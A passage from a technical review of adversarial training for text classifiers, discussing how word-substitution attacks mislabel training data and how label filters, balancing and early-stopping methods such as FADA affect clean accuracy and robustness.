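The argument from separation is much weaker for text. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes tests made from small edits that change the correct label, sometimes by replacing a single word. *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) notes that such tests exist for many tasks, including sentiment analysis, claim verification and reading comprehension.

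If distance means the number of changed words, texts with different labels can be one word apart. Then $r$ is half a word, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can freely change even one word. Limiting the attacker to synonyms helps only if the synonyms preserve the label. Because "fine" can replace either "excellent" or "passable", an attacker could turn both "the acting is excellent" and "the acting is passable" into "the acting is fine". If the original labels were positive and negative, every classifier must get one of the two rewrites wrong.

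Whether text classifiers must lose clean accuracy to become robust therefore depends on which rewrites the attacker may use. FreeLB improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler in every comparison in the previous section, so modest robustness is possible without losing clean accuracy. But those classifiers were still easy to fool, and the results don't show how much clean accuracy a very robust one would lose.

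### Wrong labels

The example with "fine" points to wrong labels as a cause, and a filter can remove them. If a rewrite changes a text's correct label and the developer keeps the old one, the classifier trains on the wrong label.

Wrong labels from an attack can do more harm than the same number scattered at random, because the attack concentrates them on particular words. Random errors are spread over a large training set, where correct examples outnumber them. Suppose "unremarkable" appears in 20 negative reviews and two positive ones. An attack then replaces "understated" with "unremarkable" in 30 positive reviews, and the developer adds the altered reviews to the training set, still labeled positive. Now 32 of the 52 reviews containing "unremarkable" are positive, so the classifier can learn to treat the word as praise. Thirty errors are fewer than one in 2,000 of the SST-2 training sentences,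 but they are enough to reverse the evidence for this word. Concentrated errors could also help explain why a classifier trained only on adversarial rewrites scored about 15% on clean SST-2, far worse than guessing.

Wrong labels may become more common during training. When Tsipras and colleagues attacked robust image classifiers with perturbations much larger than those used in training, the altered images often looked like real members of another class. The same attack on ordinary classifiers produced images that looked like the originals with added noise. A robust classifier has learned to ignore meaningless changes, so the changes that still fool it are more likely to be meaningful. If text behaves the same way, an attack that generates new rewrites against an improving classifier will produce more and more rewrites that no longer match their labels.

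TRADES has the same problem, even though its second term doesn't use the label. That term penalizes the model for giving different outputs on the clean and perturbed inputs, which is wrong when the two inputs differ in meaning.

Meng and Wattenhofer's results on AG News suggest that wrong labels do not always lower clean accuracy. This may be because many words in a news item usually indicate its topic, so a few misleading ones matter less.

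### Unusual wording

An adversarial rewrite of a text can keep the original label and still be unlike anything a user would write. Adding many such rewrites shifts the training data away from the ordinary text used to measure clean accuracy.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, measured one form of this shift using n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words. They counted how often each n-gram occurs in the training set, then averaged these counts over all the n-grams in a text. They compared the averages before and after six word-substitution attacks on three kinds of classifier, using texts from IMDB and AG News.

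| Length of sequence | Rarer after the attack | Unchanged | More common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| 2 words | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 3 words | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 words | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% |

In one example, an attack changed "will be impressed by this tired retread" to "will be stunning by this tired retread", which is ungrammatical. "Stunning" occurs more often in the training set than "impressed" (22 times versus six), but "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occur there.

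Most random substitutions would also break up familiar word pairs, so without a random baseline, the 93.5% figure does not show that the attacks target rare wording. In a more informative test, Lu and colleagues made random substitutions in IMDB reviews and separated those that lowered the average count from those that raised it. Classifiers were about as confident in the correct label on the texts with more common wording as on the originals, but less confident on those with rarer wording. However, rarer substitutes may also distort the meaning more often, and the test does not separate the two effects.

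Rare wording probably also makes wrong labels more damaging. If a word pair never occurs in clean text, no clean example can correct what the classifier learns about that pair from a mislabelled rewrite.

But rare wording alone does not seem to explain the drop in clean accuracy. Lu and colleagues trained classifiers on mixtures of synonym vectors in two ways. The gradient version moved each mixture in the direction that raised the loss, and the frequency version moved it towards synonyms that formed rarer word pairs. On IMDB, the frequency version reduced clean accuracy less than the gradient version did with all three classifiers, whereas it should have reduced it more if rare wording were the main source of harm. The last row of the table averages accuracy over three attacks on each classifier.

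| IMDB, % | Ordinary | Gradient | Frequency (word pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, convolutional network | 88.7 | 83.8 | 87.6 |
| Clean accuracy, recurrent network | 87.4 | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Clean accuracy, BERT | 94.1 | 92.9 | 93.3 |
| Average accuracy under attack | 10.7 | 68.2 | 69.3 |

On AG News, the two versions differed by at most 0.3 points in clean accuracy, and the gradient version was slightly more robust. The IMDB results suggest that perturbations chosen to raise the loss can lower clean accuracy more than unfamiliar wording alone would, and that some of this loss in accuracy occurs without improving robustness. This is encouraging for filters, but the evidence is indirect because the classifiers trained on blends of word vectors rather than actual rewrites.

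### Perturbations too large to fit

Adversarial training pushes the classifier to give the same label to every permitted variant of a text. As the permitted perturbations grow, the decision boundary has to bend around larger regions. A classifier that cannot fit this boundary will only approximate it, and may then mislabel some clean texts as well.

Yang and colleagues' results on MNIST show this with two networks of different sizes. With the strongest TRADES setting, the smaller network reached 97.5% clean accuracy on both training and test images, so it could not fully fit even the training set. After ordinary training, it reached 99.2% on test images. The larger network reached 99.6% with the same TRADES setting, slightly above its result after ordinary training.

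BERT seems to have plenty of capacity. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) trained it on SST-2 with FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, using ten ascent steps each. The loss on perturbed training texts fell almost to zero within a few epochs, while the loss on perturbed test texts kept rising. When they attacked the training texts again from new random starting points, the FreeLB and TAVAT classifiers still labelled nearly all of them correctly, but did much worse once the attack used more than about ten steps. They conclude that BERT memorises the adversarial training data.

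A model like BERT can fit perturbations of this size, but the danger is that it can also fit wrong labels. A small network may fail to learn a mislabelled example that contradicts the rest of its data, whereas BERT can learn both and may then mislabel similar clean texts.

Zhu and Rao reduced the memorisation with flooding, which replaces the training loss $J$ with $|J-b|+b$. With $b = 0.1$, training pushes the loss back up whenever it falls below 0.1. Moderate dropout helped less. The loss on perturbed test texts still rose over time, and accuracy under attack fell as they increased the dropout rate. However, flooding acts on the average loss, so it does not distinguish mislabelled examples from correctly labelled but difficult ones.

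### Learning to ignore words that matter

Adversarial training teaches a classifier that certain changes to a text should not affect its answer. If the classifier generalizes this too broadly, it also ignores changes that do alter the correct label. Researchers call this excessive invariance.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested classifiers with two opposite attacks. The synonym attack is meant to change the classifier's prediction while the correct label stays the same. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite, which should usually change the correct label, and succeeds if the prediction stays the same. In one example, a classifier labeled two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates, and still did so after the attack replaced "difference" with "sameness" in one of them.

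Chen and colleagues used sentence-pair tasks, where replacing a word with its antonym is likely to change the label. In MNLI and SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In QQP and MRPC, it decides whether two questions or two sentences, respectively, mean the same thing. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with others that have similar word vectors throughout training. The success rates count only attacks on texts that the classifier had labelled correctly beforehand. For the antonym attack, they left out pairs whose label an antonym was unlikely to change.

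| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 84.0 → 83.8 | 36.6 → 10.6 | 57.5 → 63.3 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 87.7 → 86.2 | 30.9 → 10.0 | 55.9 → 67.2 |
| QQP, BERT | 90.8 → 90.9 | 21.2 → 4.8 | 44.9 → 50.1 |
| QQP, RoBERTa | 91.2 → 91.3 | 18.9 → 4.9 | 40.5 → 46.1 |
| SNLI, BERT | 90.8 → 90.0 | 27.5 → 4.2 | 69.9 → 72.1 |
| MRPC, BERT | 85.4 → 85.6 | 8.2 → 3.2 | 67.8 → 77.2 |

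SAFER made every classifier harder to fool with synonyms and easier to fool with antonyms. Chen and colleagues explain this by a mismatch between how far an edit moves a text and how much it changes the meaning. A synonym attack may replace many words and move a text a long way without changing its label, while a single antonym may change the label but move the text only a little. A classifier that learns to give the same answer across the longer distance will often do so across the shorter one too.

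Wrong labels may also contribute. SAFER chooses replacement words using vectors that reflect which words appear in similar contexts, and antonyms often do. Some of the "synonyms" in training may therefore have been antonyms, which would have directly trained the classifier to ignore the difference between a word and its opposite. A filter could remove those examples.

The absolute figures for antonym attacks are probably too high, because swapping in an antonym does not always change the correct label. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a speaker praises the weather and suggests going out, and replacing "great" with "bad" does not change whether the speaker recommends outdoor activities. This matters less for the comparison before and after training. A bigger limitation is that another method, A2T, did not consistently show the same effect. With BERT, A2T lowered the success rate of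 antonym attacks from 57.5% to 56.5% on MNLI and from 44.9% to 36.3% on QQP. With RoBERTa, it raised the success rate by one or two points. A2T also protected less well against synonym attacks, so excessive invariance may appear mainly when the training is strong. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of swapping antonyms, they found the trade-off on QQP but no significant trade-off on MNLI.

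Their own remedy adds examples instead of removing them. For each text $x$, it generates a synonym version $x_s$ and an antonym version $x_a$, and adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\max\big(0,\ d(x,x_s)+m-d(x,x_a)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the classifier's internal representations of two texts. The penalty disappears only when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin $m$. For BERT on MNLI, training with this penalty cut the success rate of antonym attacks to 34.3% and left clean accuracy at 84.7%, but synonym attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 10.6% after SAFER. A filter alone probably would not reduce antonym attacks as much. It can stop adversarial training from making the classifier ignore more words, but the ordinarily trained BERT already kept its answer after 57.5% of the antonym attacks.

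Clean accuracy barely reflects these effects. It changed by less than a point in five of the six rows and rose slightly in three of them. An ordinary test set rarely contains two versions of a text that differ in one decisive word, so a classifier can ignore that word and still classify most texts correctly from the remaining words. On MRPC, BERT's clean accuracy rose by 0.2 points while the success rate of antonym attacks rose by more than nine points.

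## Removing examples with wrong labels or unnatural text

A person can often tell quickly that a rewritten text no longer fits its label or that it sounds unnatural. Most word-substitution attacks have rules to prevent both problems, but these rules miss many bad examples, so some researchers have added separate checks before training.

### The rules built into attacks

The rules already described include TextFooler's checks on part of speech and sentence similarity, and caps on the share of changed words. TextFooler also requires the vectors of the old and new words to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.)

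Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give examples of TextFooler rewrites that change a text's meaning despite these rules. The attack changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", replacing adjectives with adjectives and a noun with a noun. A cap on changed words doesn't help when replacing one word is enough to change the meaning, as when TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable".

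Morris and colleagues asked ten people per example whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those from an older attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. This is compatible with the 92% label agreement that Jin and colleagues found for TextFooler, because an attack can change a negative review's meaning and leave it negative.

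They then raised the thresholds until the judges agreed, on average, that the rewrites kept the original meaning. The new minimum similarity was 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, with a different model used to compare sentences. They also added LanguageTool, a grammar checker. In the table, attack success is the percentage of attempted texts for which the attack found a rewrite that fooled BERT. Yelp is a set of customer reviews labelled positive or negative.

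| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1 to 5), original → strict rules | Attack success, original → strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0 → 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2 → 5.3 |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6 → 10.6 |

The word-similarity threshold accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. Without it, attack success on MR rose from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

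Strict rules leave few examples to train on. From the 9,595 training reviews in MR, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples with its original rules and 825 with the strict ones. Adding the larger set to the training data lowered BERT's clean accuracy, while adding the smaller set raised it slightly. But the larger set had about nine times as many examples, so the drop in accuracy may come from their number rather than their quality. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust on average over five training runs. Robustness varied a lot between runs, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one classifier per training set and seen a gain by chance.

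Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested the rules one at a time on AG News. Word similarity scored 0.98 at separating synonyms from antonyms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored only 0.63 at separating them from synonyms of the wrong sense. For example, "recommend" can mean "praise" or "urge", but only "praise" fits "I highly recommend it". For other forms of the same word, such as "recommends", it scored 0.43, so a higher threshold tends to favour ungrammatical replacements over true synonyms.

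Sentence similarity is even less useful. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a text with random common words, the similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity no more than replacing them with synonyms. The grammar checker, LanguageTool, also missed most errors. When Chiang and Lee corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs in each of 1,039 grammatical texts, it reported an average of 0.97 errors.

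### Checking the label directly

The similarity rules measure how close a rewrite is to the original, but a training example only needs to keep its label. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022) presents PLAT, an attack with a filter for label changes. PLAT removes a whole phrase, uses a language model to generate up to 5,000 replacements, and discards those that fit another label better than the original one.

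For the filter, they trained a second language model to predict missing words in texts from the dataset, with the correct label placed in front of each text. The model can then estimate how likely a phrase is under any label. For a replacement phrase $b$ with words $z_1,\dots,z_m$ and a label $y$, the likelihood is

$$L(b,y)=\prod_{k=1}^{m}P\big(z_k \mid \text{the rest of the text},\,y\big)$$

The filter compares the original label with its strongest competitor:

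$$R=\frac{L(b,y)}{\max_{y'\neq y}L(b,y')}$$

It keeps the phrase only if $R$ is at least 1. Suppose a negative review says the quality of the food "has really plummeted", and the attack proposes replacing "plummeted" with "soared". If the model gives "soared" a probability of 0.001 under the negative label and 0.004 under the positive one, $R$ is 0.25 and the filter rejects the word. Another attack, CLARE, did make this replacement, while PLAT produced "has also somewhat plummeted".

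Volunteers who judged 100 successful attacks on Yelp reviews found that the changes kept the original sentiment 77.1% of the time for PLAT, 49.8% for CLARE and 53.5% for a third attack, MAYA. Only 39.8% of PLAT's changes preserved the full meaning. The attacks also differ in how they generate phrases, so the filter may not explain all of PLAT's advantage in keeping the sentiment.

To isolate the filter, Lei and colleagues trained classifiers on PLAT's output with and without it and measured clean accuracy on Yelp.

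| Training data | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reviews only | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Original and adversarial reviews | 88.6 | 89.2 |

The filter helped more when the training data contained no original reviews to counteract the wrong labels. But Lei and colleagues do not report the number of adversarial reviews or the result of training on the original reviews alone, so the table does not show how much of the lost accuracy the filter recovered. The BERT classifier they attacked had a clean accuracy of 91.8%. If its training was comparable, training on the filtered examples still lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

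Training only on adversarial text reduced clean accuracy far less on Yelp reviews than on SST-2, where Zhu, Gu and colleagues found it was about 15%. These reviews average 130 words, so an altered one still contains plenty of evidence for its label.

Because PLAT's filter is trained on the same data as the classifier, it can remove some of the most useful adversarial examples along with the mislabelled ones. Suppose positive film reviews in the training data tend to say "film" and negative ones tend to say "movie". The filter's language model will also learn this pattern, and may then reject a positive review in which the attack has only changed "film" to "movie". That review still has the right label, and training on it could teach the classifier to ignore the difference between the two words.

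PLAT is also slow. It took about 160 minutes to produce 100 adversarial Yelp reviews on one graphics card, so 10,000 reviews would take about 11 days.

### Four filters in a row

*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) filtered a much larger set of adversarial examples made to fool toxicity detectors. Each example is a rewrite of a toxic text and is labelled "toxic". A rewrite that is still toxic is a valid training example, and the filter should remove rewrites that have become harmless.

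One study ran 25 attack variants against three toxicity detectors. The attacks started from toxic Wikipedia discussion comments (the Jigsaw dataset) and tweets, and altered each text until a detector labelled it benign. One attack changed "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle and this state!" to "We have capable geeks running Seattle and this state!" The new sentence is benign, as the detector says, but adversarial training would teach the detector that it is toxic. Replacing "imbecile" with "knucklehead" in another text produced a valid example because the result was still toxic.

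The attacks produced 936,742 examples, which went through four steps:

1. Exact duplicates drop out. Different attacks often produce the same rewrite.
2. LanguageTool removes texts with poor grammar.
3. A classifier trained on 2,370 human-rated texts removes unnatural ones.
4. Two models check the label, and a text stays only if both label it toxic. One is Mistral-7B, a general language model that receives five worked examples in its prompt. The other is a toxicity classifier that Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues trained further on about 2,600 adversarial examples with human labels.

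After each step, human annotators rated a random sample of about 200 texts. (The published percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of exactly 200.)

| After this step | Examples left | Still toxic, % | Natural, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 936,742 | 88.53 | 79.63 |
| Duplicate removal | 475,248 | 88.78 | 81.63 |
| Grammar check | 425,048 | 88.71 | 80.90 |
| Naturalness classifier | 401,782 | 87.97 | 85.25 |
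| Label check | 264,672 | 94.17 | 85.99 |

The grammar check removed 50,200 examples and improved neither rating, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that LanguageTool misses many errors. The naturalness classifier seems to have done better, but with samples of 200, its gain of 4.4 points could easily be due to chance. The rise in toxicity after the label check, from 88% to 94%, is less likely to be due to chance.

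### How many valid examples the label check removed

The human ratings also give a rough estimate of how many examples with valid labels the label check removed. Before the check, about 88% of the 401,782 examples were toxic, or 353,400. Afterwards, about 94% of the remaining 264,672 were toxic, or 249,200. The check therefore removed about 104,200 toxic examples, which had valid labels and made up 76% of the 137,110 examples it removed.

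This estimate is calculated from two samples of about 200, and sampling error gives it a range of roughly 61% to 91%. Even at the lower end, the check removed more valid examples than invalid ones. On the central estimate, it removed about two thirds of the examples with wrong labels and nearly 30% of those with correct labels.

Much of this loss comes from requiring both models to agree, because a toxic text drops out if either model misses it. In a separate test, the specialised classifier recognised 93% of toxic texts, so alone it would have lost only about 7%. Mistral-7B, in its best configuration, was right 76% of the time and probably caused most of the rest. It is a small model from 2023, and a current one would presumably make fewer mistakes.

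Discarding valid examples matters little if plenty of similar ones remain. But toxic texts that Mistral-7B fails to recognise are likely to be subtle or unusual, and such examples may be the most useful for training a detector. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025), a paper on filtering generated training data, warns against always keeping the safest outputs in ordinary augmentation. It cites text classification experiments in which more complex paraphrases improved classifiers more than cautious ones, provided they kept the meaning.

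### Training on the filtered examples

To test whether the pipeline helps, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues retrained DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and detoxify (a publicly available toxicity detector). They trained each one on 1.48 million Jigsaw comments, with or without adversarial examples. They cut the unfiltered set of adversarial examples to the size of the filtered one, about 198,000, so that any benefit from filtering could not be due to having fewer adversarial examples.

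The measure of clean performance is an F1 score instead of accuracy. For the toxic class, F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the detector flags. The reported score is the average of F1 over the toxic and benign classes, so the far more numerous benign comments don't dominate it. Attack success is the percentage of 38,539 adversarial test texts that the detector labels benign. These texts come from the earlier attacks, not from new attacks on the retrained detectors.

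| Adversarial training data | DistilBERT, clean F1 | DistilBERT, attack success | detoxify, clean F1 | detoxify, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.38 | 74.99 | 84.04 | 54.28 |
| Unfiltered | 79.24 | 16.55 | 82.61 | 22.92 |
| Filtered | 80.41 | 14.58 | 82.82 | 23.25 |

Training on unfiltered adversarial examples lowered DistilBERT's clean F1 by 2.14 points, and filtering recovered 1.17 of them. For detoxify, filtering recovered only 0.21 of the 1.43 points lost. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so a difference as small as 0.21 could come from random initialization.

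The comparison also does not show that the label check produced the gain. The unfiltered examples appear to be a random sample of the original pool, about half of which were duplicates. If so, the filtered set contained more distinct texts at the same size, which alone could have helped. Separating the effects would require a third training set with only the duplicates removed.

The robustness test also favours the filtered training set, because the test examples went through the same four steps. Toxic texts that the label check wrongly rejects are missing from both the training and the test data, so failing to learn from them doesn't lower a detector's score. A real attacker has no reason to write only texts that pass the filter. Even on this favourable test, filtering left detoxify slightly easier to fool.

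Augmentation may also have done little damage in the TaeBench experiment, leaving little for the filter to repair. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), augmentation lowered clean accuracy on Jigsaw by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 points for RoBERTa. That experiment used one adversarial example for every three clean ones, whereas the TaeBench experiment used about one for every seven or eight. The filter might recover more accuracy when the proportion of adversarial examples is higher, but it could also fail.

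### False alarms on benign text

Every adversarial example in the TaeBench training set has the label "toxic", so a detector can learn to treat odd wording itself as a sign of toxicity. Removing examples with wrong labels does not prevent this.

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues also ran the attacks in reverse, altering benign texts until a detector labelled them toxic. They filtered the 102,667 results with the same steps, except that the label check kept benign texts, and 4,193 remained. The label check removed 90% of the texts that reached it. This set has no human ratings, so it is unclear whether the attacks had made the removed texts toxic or the checkers were wrong.

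Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues added 1,510 of these benign examples to the Jigsaw training set. In a balanced version, they repeated the benign examples until there were as many as the toxic adversarial ones, which would take about 130 copies of each. The table gives the percentage of benign adversarial test texts that each detector wrongly labelled toxic.

| Adversarial training data | DistilBERT | detoxify |
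|---|---|---|
| None | 56.38 | 1.59 |
| Unfiltered toxic | 76.31 | 23.81 |
| Filtered toxic | 75.05 | 23.02 |
| Filtered toxic and benign | 65.52 | 20.63 |
| Filtered toxic and benign, balanced | 53.02 | 3.97 |

Adversarial training raised false alarms by 20 points or more, and filtering hardly reduced them. Balancing the labels removed nearly all the increase. It also raised DistilBERT's clean F1 to 82.04, higher than without adversarial training, but attack success on this model rose slightly, from 14.58% to 16.29%. Detoxify's clean F1 fell from 82.82 to 82.39.

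The detoxify percentages seem to come from only 126 texts, the benign test texts made from tweets, because they match whole numbers out of 126 but not out of 1,575, the number made from Jigsaw comments. If so, filtering prevented one false alarm, and balancing cut false alarms from 26 to 5. In another experiment in the same paper, detoxify wrongly flagged 81% of the Jigsaw texts, so its low false-alarm rate here may not hold for other text.

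The unbalanced version raises a doubt about the earlier comparison. Adding 1,510 benign examples, less than 0.1% of the training set, increased DistilBERT's clean F1 from 80.41 to 81.87, a larger gain than the 1.17 points from the whole filtering pipeline. These few examples may be extraordinarily useful, but it is at least as likely that F1 varies by a point or so between training runs. If so, the 1.17-point gain is also weak evidence that filtering helps.

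### Newer language models as label checkers

Better language models should check labels more accurately, and some recent measurements are encouraging. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding misleading shortcuts in text classifiers, uses a language model to decide which rewritten texts to accept. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted rewrites had kept their label, including 49 of 50 online comments and 45 of 50 sentence pairs. The errors in the sentence pairs were subtle, such as a contradiction that had weakened into a neutral statement.

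These rewrites were small edits designed to remove a suspected shortcut, so they were probably easier to judge than text from an attack that searches for a classifier's mistakes. The audit also covered only accepted rewrites, so it does not measure how many valid ones the language model rejected. Losing valid examples was the main drawback of filtering in TaeBench.

*SPARTA* (2025) tested language models on harder material, 310 pairs of original and adversarial prompts for a system that picks out objects in images. Changing the language model's instructions raised its F1 against human judgements of whether the paraphrase was valid from 0.641 to 0.680. Adding text-pattern rules and a similarity threshold raised it to 0.749, the best result. A weak similarity rule can evidently still be useful alongside a language model.

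A checker that predicts each label from the text alone will also reject some undamaged texts. In *LBA* (2026), a paper on a new attack, GPT-4o gave the correct label to 91.5% of unaltered MR reviews and 89.4% of unaltered AG News texts. A developer who discarded every text on which GPT-4o disagreed with the dataset would therefore lose about one in twelve MR reviews even without an attack. Showing the checker both the original and altered texts and testing whether the label has changed might avoid some of these losses.

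There is less evidence on clean accuracy. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 extra training examples for the sentence-pair task SNLI. Clean accuracy went from 89.0% to 89.1%, and accuracy on a new set of Gemini's edits rose from 85.0% to 87.9%. However, Lin checked a tenth of the examples by hand, judged them good enough and skipped the automatic label check. The edits also change the correct label on purpose, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Lin made the training examples from sentences in the SNLI test set and measured clean accuracy on that same set, which could have hidden a small loss.

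*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a clearer gain in classifying opinions of one aspect of a product or service, such as a restaurant's food. Training on edited reviews that had passed validation raised clean accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4%, while edits from two simpler methods lowered it slightly. On edited test reviews, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 74.6%, compared with 68.7% after training on edits from prompting alone. The methods also generate their edits differently, so validation may account for only part of the gain.

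## Keeping perturbed examples on the right side of the decision boundary

Checking labels takes a human reader or a second model, but another kind of filter needs only the classifier itself. It checks where a perturbed example lies relative to the decision boundary and moves back any example that has gone too far across. The idea comes from image classification, where the filter stops the gradient ascent early. The text version reverses the change to a single word.

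### Stopping the ascent early

PGD normally takes a fixed number of ascent steps, even if the predicted label flips after two. The remaining steps move the image deep into another class's region, among clean images with a different label. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, call this "cross-over mixture" and argue that it makes both groups hard for a network to fit. They trained a small network on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and plotted the outputs of one inner layer. Perturbed images from the two classes overlapped heavily after 20 ascent steps, but stayed mostly apart when the ascent stopped as soon as the label flipped.

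Their method, friendly adversarial training, looks for the mildest perturbation that still fools the classifier:

$$\tilde{x}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)-\min_{k}L\big(f_\theta(x'),k\big)\ge\rho$$

The constraint means that the classifier must prefer some wrong label $k$ to the correct label $y$ by a margin of at least $\rho$. Among the perturbed images $x'$ that satisfy it, the method picks the one with the lowest loss, whereas ordinary adversarial training looks for the highest. A simple stopping rule approximates this:

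1. Check which label the classifier gives the current image.
2. If the label is still correct, take another ascent step, up to a maximum of $K$ steps.
3. Once the label is wrong, take $\tau$ more steps (still within the maximum) and stop.

If $K=10$ and the prediction flips after step 4, setting $\tau=0$ returns the image from step 4, $\tau=2$ returns the image from step 6, and ordinary PGD returns the image from step 10. If the prediction never flips, the image gets all ten steps. The rule weakens examples but discards none. Training also gets harder automatically, because a more robust network needs more steps before its prediction flips.

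Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that clean accuracy kept falling as they raised $\tau$, while accuracy under attack levelled off at about $\tau=2$. On CIFAR-10, a large network reached 89.3% clean accuracy and 46.1% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for ordinary adversarial training, figures they took from another paper. They concluded that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy.

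An independent test was less favourable. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with and without early stopping and kept the other settings fixed. They raised $\tau$ by one at two points during training and tried three schedules. AutoAttack combines four attacks and is stronger than PGD.

| Ascent during training | Clean accuracy | Under 10-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
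|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 82.5 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
| Early stopping, $\tau$ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.5 | 52.7 | 46.6 |
| Early stopping, $\tau$ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.6 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| Early stopping, $\tau$ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.7 | 52.9 | 46.0 |

Early stopping raised clean accuracy by three to four points. Robustness hardly fell when measured with PGD, but it fell by about two points or slightly more when measured with AutoAttack. This is a good trade-off for most purposes. By the same arithmetic as for augmentation on SST-2, taking all the steps leads to fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than 55% to 68% of the images, depending on the schedule.

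### Putting back the last word

In 2022, Zhu, Gu and colleagues adapted the idea to word substitution in the paper that supplied many of the baseline results above. Their method, friendly adversarial data augmentation (FADA), runs an ordinary word-substitution attack on a training text, then restores the last word the attack changed.

This invented review has 20 words: "a warm, funny and deeply moving film about two brothers who try to save the family farm one last summer". Its label is positive, which the classifier scores at 0.98. The attack changes one word at a time.

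1. "Moving" becomes "affecting", and the score falls to 0.90.
2. "Funny" becomes "comical", and the score falls to 0.66.
3. "Warm" becomes "tepid", and the score falls to 0.31. The predicted label is now negative, so the attack stops.
4. FADA puts "warm" back. The new training example begins "a warm, comical and deeply affecting film" and has the label "positive", which the classifier still scores at 0.66.

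Ordinary augmentation would have trained the classifier on the "tepid" version. Restoring the last changed word is enough because this kind of attack changes one word at a time and stops as soon as the classifier gets the text wrong, so the classifier must have been right just before the last change. If an attack changed several words at once, restoring one of them might not correct the prediction.

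In friendly adversarial training, Zhang, Xu and colleagues keep images that have just crossed the decision boundary, so the network still trains on examples it misclassifies. FADA instead keeps texts that have not quite crossed it, and Zhu, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they use "friendly" in a slightly different sense.

When the attack needs only one substitution, restoring the last substituted word returns the original sentence. FADA also returns the original sentence when the attack changes nothing. Its output therefore contains some copies of clean text, possibly many on a dataset of short sentences like SST-2. Zhu, Gu and colleagues do not report how many.

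### Why one word moved clean accuracy from 15% to 93%

FADA grew out of an experiment on SST-2. Zhu, Gu and colleagues trained one BERT classifier only on rewrites that had flipped the label, and another only on the same rewrites with the last word restored. Both learned their training data almost perfectly. On clean sentences, the first scored about 15% and the second about 93%, which is roughly what a classifier trained on the original data scored. They concluded that adversarial examples become extremely harmful once they cross the decision boundary.

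Random guessing between two labels would be about 50% accurate. A classifier that scores 15% has learned to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones fairly well, but it swaps the labels. Reversing all its predictions would make it about 85% accurate.

The likely explanation is that the rewrites contain words that the attacked classifier links to the opposite label. An attack on a positive review uses words that push the prediction towards "negative". If the developer labels the result "positive", a new classifier learns that those words indicate praise and misreads them in clean reviews. Zhu, Gu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but there is good evidence for a similar effect in images.

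Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features". Let a feature $f$ assign a number to each input, and let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The feature is useful but non-robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

The feature tends to agree with the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose a permitted perturbation $\delta$ that makes it indicate the wrong label. The preference for "film" over "movie" in the earlier example would be such a feature.

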